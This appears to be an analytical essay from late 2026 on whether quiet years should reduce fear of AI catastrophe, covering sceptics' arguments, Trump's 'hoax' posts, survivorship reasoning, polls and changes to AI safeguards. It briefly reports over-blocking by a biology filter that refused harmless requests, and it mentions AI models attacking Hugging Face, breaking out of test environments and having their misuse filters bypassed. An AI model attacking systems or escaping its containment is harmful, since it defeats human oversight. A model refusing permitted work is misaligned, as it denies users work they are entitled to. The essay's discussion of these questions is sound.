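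Anyone who compiles a list of extinction warnings must be alive to do it, so none of the warnings on Mueller's list can have come true, however great the danger was. Some of the dangers he mentions may also have receded because people took them seriously. He quotes with approval a newspaper editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". The United States and Russia have since dismantled most of their nuclear warheads. Mueller can fairly say that Morgenthau was wrong to call the war unpreventable, but he can't fairly say that the fear of it was pointless.

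If humanity is still here in ten years, he writes, those who put the risk at 10% will be free to boast that they were "90 percent right". They would be wrong to boast, because a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% would have a better score. Forecasting contests often score a forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, so a lower score is better. After ten years of survival, the 10% forecast would score 0.01 and the 0.1% forecast 0.000001. But this would be only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, because survival was likely on either view. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should afterwards trust the sceptic about 53% and the alarmist about 47%.

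Others compare AI with the Y2K bug, as Smith (2026) does in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*. A line below the title says that the nation needs to modernise safely. As that line suggests, the comparison need not be an argument against safeguards, since many of the Y2K repairs were necessary. The comparison fails because programmers understood the Y2K fault, knew how to repair it and knew when it would strike. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe. Nobody knows when a superintelligence will exist, so no single date can test the warnings about AI as New Year's Day 2000 could test those about Y2K.

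### Trump and the "hoax"

The dispute had been conducted in essays until September 2026, when it reached the White House. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and posted that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Days later Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI backed him.

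On 14 September President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He likened it to climate change and to the investigation of his links with Russia, which he also calls hoaxes. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump's main stated reason for resisting limits was that they would help China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Sacks and his fellow podcasters had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated campaign tied to the coming elections. Such a campaign would explain why people were repeating the warnings, but the warnings could still be true. Neither argument depends on how AI models behave or on the absence of a catastrophe.

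Trump's position also changed from week to week. The day before the "hoax" posts, he was not against some guardrails, according to Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026). On 29 September he announced an accord with AI companies that would include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China.

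At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" in place of "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposes only global rules could still accept strict national ones. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety.

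### Doubts that rest on other evidence

Some of the best-known sceptics have reasons other than the years without catastrophe. Gary Marcus, the critic of Anthropic's Mythos release, rejects the forecast of extinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He argues that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would still need a way to kill every human being, and says he has never seen anyone work that out convincingly. He thinks AI carries many real risks, and he complains that talk of extinction has made the leading companies richer by attracting more investment.

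Marcus is right to demand an explanation of how AI would cause extinction. For the year 2000 problem, officials could explain in detail how a two-digit year would stop a payroll. But people who expect to face a much more capable opponent may be unable to say how they would lose, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing the moves. The lack of an explanation still lowers the estimated probability of extinction, by an amount that depends on how far one expects AI to surpass people.

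Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will transform society suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people to adopt them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. In medicine, a widely used tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

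Narayanan and Kapoor also tried to make predictions that could prove them wrong. When the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, they could have claimed it as support, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who had moved towards their view because of GPT-5 might not have understood it. Their argument was about institutions and would hold even if the models improved quickly.

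Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have doubts about sudden catastrophe, but these lead them to favour different safeguards rather than fewer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They also point to a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved fast, and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They want more spending on society's ability to withstand AI accidents and misuse, which they consider the most neglected defence.

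| Sceptic | Main reason for doubt | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Rival models stay close together | One company pulling far ahead |
| Ball | Industry forecasts usually fail | A run of accurate forecasts from the industry |
| Mueller | Earlier alarms came to nothing | A full count showing that many alarms were right |
| Marcus | Nobody has explained how extinction would happen | A detailed account that survives criticism |
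| Kapoor and Narayanan | Institutions change slowly, and AI does worse at open-ended work | Rapid adoption in risky fields, or AI research that reviewers accept |
| Trump | The warnings resemble other alleged hoaxes, and limits would help China | None that he named |

### Nobody remembers an extinction

Unlike the other harms in this debate, extinction leaves nobody to learn from it. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) imagines two civilisations that face asteroids. One pays to detect and deflect them, and judges its policy a success. The other does nothing, and also judges its policy a success if no asteroid comes. If one does come, nobody is left to judge, so survivors always see neglect as a success.

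Philosophers disagree about what survivors should conclude from their survival. Suppose that 200 civilisations ignore a possible hazard, which is real for 100 of them and destroys half of those. Of the 150 survivors, 50 faced a real hazard. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, a survivor who began at 50% should now put the chance that the hazard is real at one in three. The opposing argument is that survivors could not have observed anything except survival, so they learn nothing from it and should stay at 50%.

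The ordinary rule seems right. If all 150 survivors put the chance that they had faced the danger at 50%, they would be too high as a group, since only a third of them faced it. The philosopher John Leslie made a related point with the story of a prisoner who lives because every member of a large firing squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the squad missed on purpose.

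In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that an "anthropic shadow" distorts the record of past disasters. A planet that had recently suffered a lethal impact would have no one left to record it, so the surviving records may make such impacts look rarer than they are. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has disputed this, arguing that people who take account of all their evidence need no special correction.

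The dispute matters less for AI than it appears to. It concerns only disasters that nobody survives, and many people would survive a ruinous cyberattack or a large accident. The warnings about extinction are also mostly about systems more capable than any that exist. Those systems could not have caused a disaster in years when nobody had built them, so on either side's reasoning those years provide little evidence about the risk of extinction.

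Having no memory of an extinction may also affect people who have never heard of the philosophical argument. In a 2025 review of human biases relevant to AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that people may underestimate extinction risks because they judge danger by the examples they can recall. They add that constant headlines about doom could make people overestimate the danger. They propose experiments to test such effects but do not run any, so their paper does not show which effect is stronger.

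### What the polls show

If years without catastrophe reduce concern about AI, concern should have fallen between 2023 and 2025, when AI spread quickly without causing one. *The AI vibe shift*, in the magazine Freethink, described such a change, with people moving from existential anxiety back to ordinary worries about work.

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans the same question about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then stayed almost level. The other polls in the table asked about survival or the pace of development, each in its own wording.

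| Date | Pollster | Opinion | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 37% |
| 2023 | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% |
| 2024 | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% |
| 2025 | Pew | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
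| October 2026 | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The Pew figures give no sign of erosion, since a fall of two points in two years is within the margin of error. The rise from YouGov's 46% to Quinnipiac's 73% is probably too large for wording alone to explain. Some of the gap must still come from wording, because a threat to survival is a milder idea than the end of the human race. In the AP-NORC poll, only 8% said AI was developing too slowly, and majorities of both parties said it was developing too fast.

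The polls of autumn 2026 cannot show what happens to opinion after a long quiet period, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July and Hubinger's post had reached 37 million views in September. Pew's figures for 2023 to 2025 are a better test, but they cover only two years and come from questions about AI in general. Someone may worry about AI because of jobs or electricity bills and have no opinion on biological safeguards. American voters also gave presidents no credit for preparing for floods, so a worried public does not guarantee that politicians will act. Still, the effect Roose predicted has had time to appear in national opinion, and it has not.

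### Why governments and companies changed their safeguards

Public concern could hold steady even if decision-makers became less worried. Since the beginning of 2025, governments and companies have loosened some AI safeguards and tightened others, usually explaining why.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes President Biden's order on AI oversight | Looser | Removing barriers to American innovation |
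| February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons | Looser | Global competition and national security |
| April 2025 | OpenAI says it may relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards | Looser | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Tighter | It could not rule out the danger |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI | Looser | Late technical standards and the burden on business |
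| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to stop training a model if it cannot guarantee adequate safeguards in advance | Looser | Competitors would carry on |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public | Tighter | The model's hacking ability |
| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows its biology filter | Looser | Too many harmless requests blocked |
| September 2026 | AI companies sign an accord with Trump on reviews | Tighter | Risks from AI, after weeks of public alarm |
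| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Tighter | Better security and alignment |

Nobody in the table gave the absence of a catastrophe as the reason for loosening a safeguard. They cited competition most often. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports Trump's version of that argument, that whoever wins with AI wins. A country or company can believe a hazard is real and still refuse to act alone, because it expects its rivals to create the hazard anyway. Evidence of danger would not persuade it to act, though an agreement with its rivals might.

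The biology filter is the clearest case of an owner loosening a safeguard on good evidence, much as the NIH had eased its rules on recombinant DNA.

Stated reasons may not be the real ones. A quiet period could make the competition argument more persuasive, since people who feel safe will give up less for safety. French ministers probably found the mask stockpile easier to cut after the mild pandemic of 2009, even though they cited budgets. But if quiet years were the main cause, safeguards should have loosened steadily as those years accumulated. Both loosening and tightening have continued, and American policy has grown somewhat stricter since June 2026. Trump issued a fuller AI order of his own that month, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's, and the accord followed in September. The June order came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain all of the change.

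A leader's words about danger may be a poor guide to what his government does. On the day Trump called the risks of AI a hoax, he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The administration had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models.

### A delay that nobody will be able to judge by its outcome

Anthropic's newest precaution will be among the hardest to assess. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment (getting an AI system to do what its makers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller experiments would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until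 its filters against misuse improved.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay. The postponement is unsurprisingly much shorter than the delay, because other companies are still training models and Anthropic's researchers are still running experiments.

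Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI brings a 5% chance of catastrophe each year once it exists. Postponing its arrival by two and a half days would then lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. Whether or not a catastrophe occurred over the next ten years, nobody would be able to tell if those days had made a difference.

But Amodei's stated purpose was to make the next model safer, and the estimate of two to three days does not measure that. Suppose that a six-week delay for safety work would, if the work succeeded, halve the chance of a serious accident with the model in its first year, from 2% to 1%. Someone who thought the work was 50% likely to have succeeded should raise that estimate to only 50.3% after a year without an accident, but lower it to 33% after an accident.

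A comparison group would help only a little. The companies that did not delay will also release models in 2027, and observers could count how often each company's models break out of test environments and how often attacks on them succeed. But the companies differ in much more than the delay, and a worldwide disaster caused by one company would harm every company's customers.

Anthropic can still let outsiders check what the delay achieved. Before training starts in January, it could list the weaknesses it meant to fix and publish test results from before and after the six weeks, such as how long hired attackers needed to reach the model's files or get past the misuse filters. If those results barely changed, the delay achieved little, even if 2027 passes without an accident.
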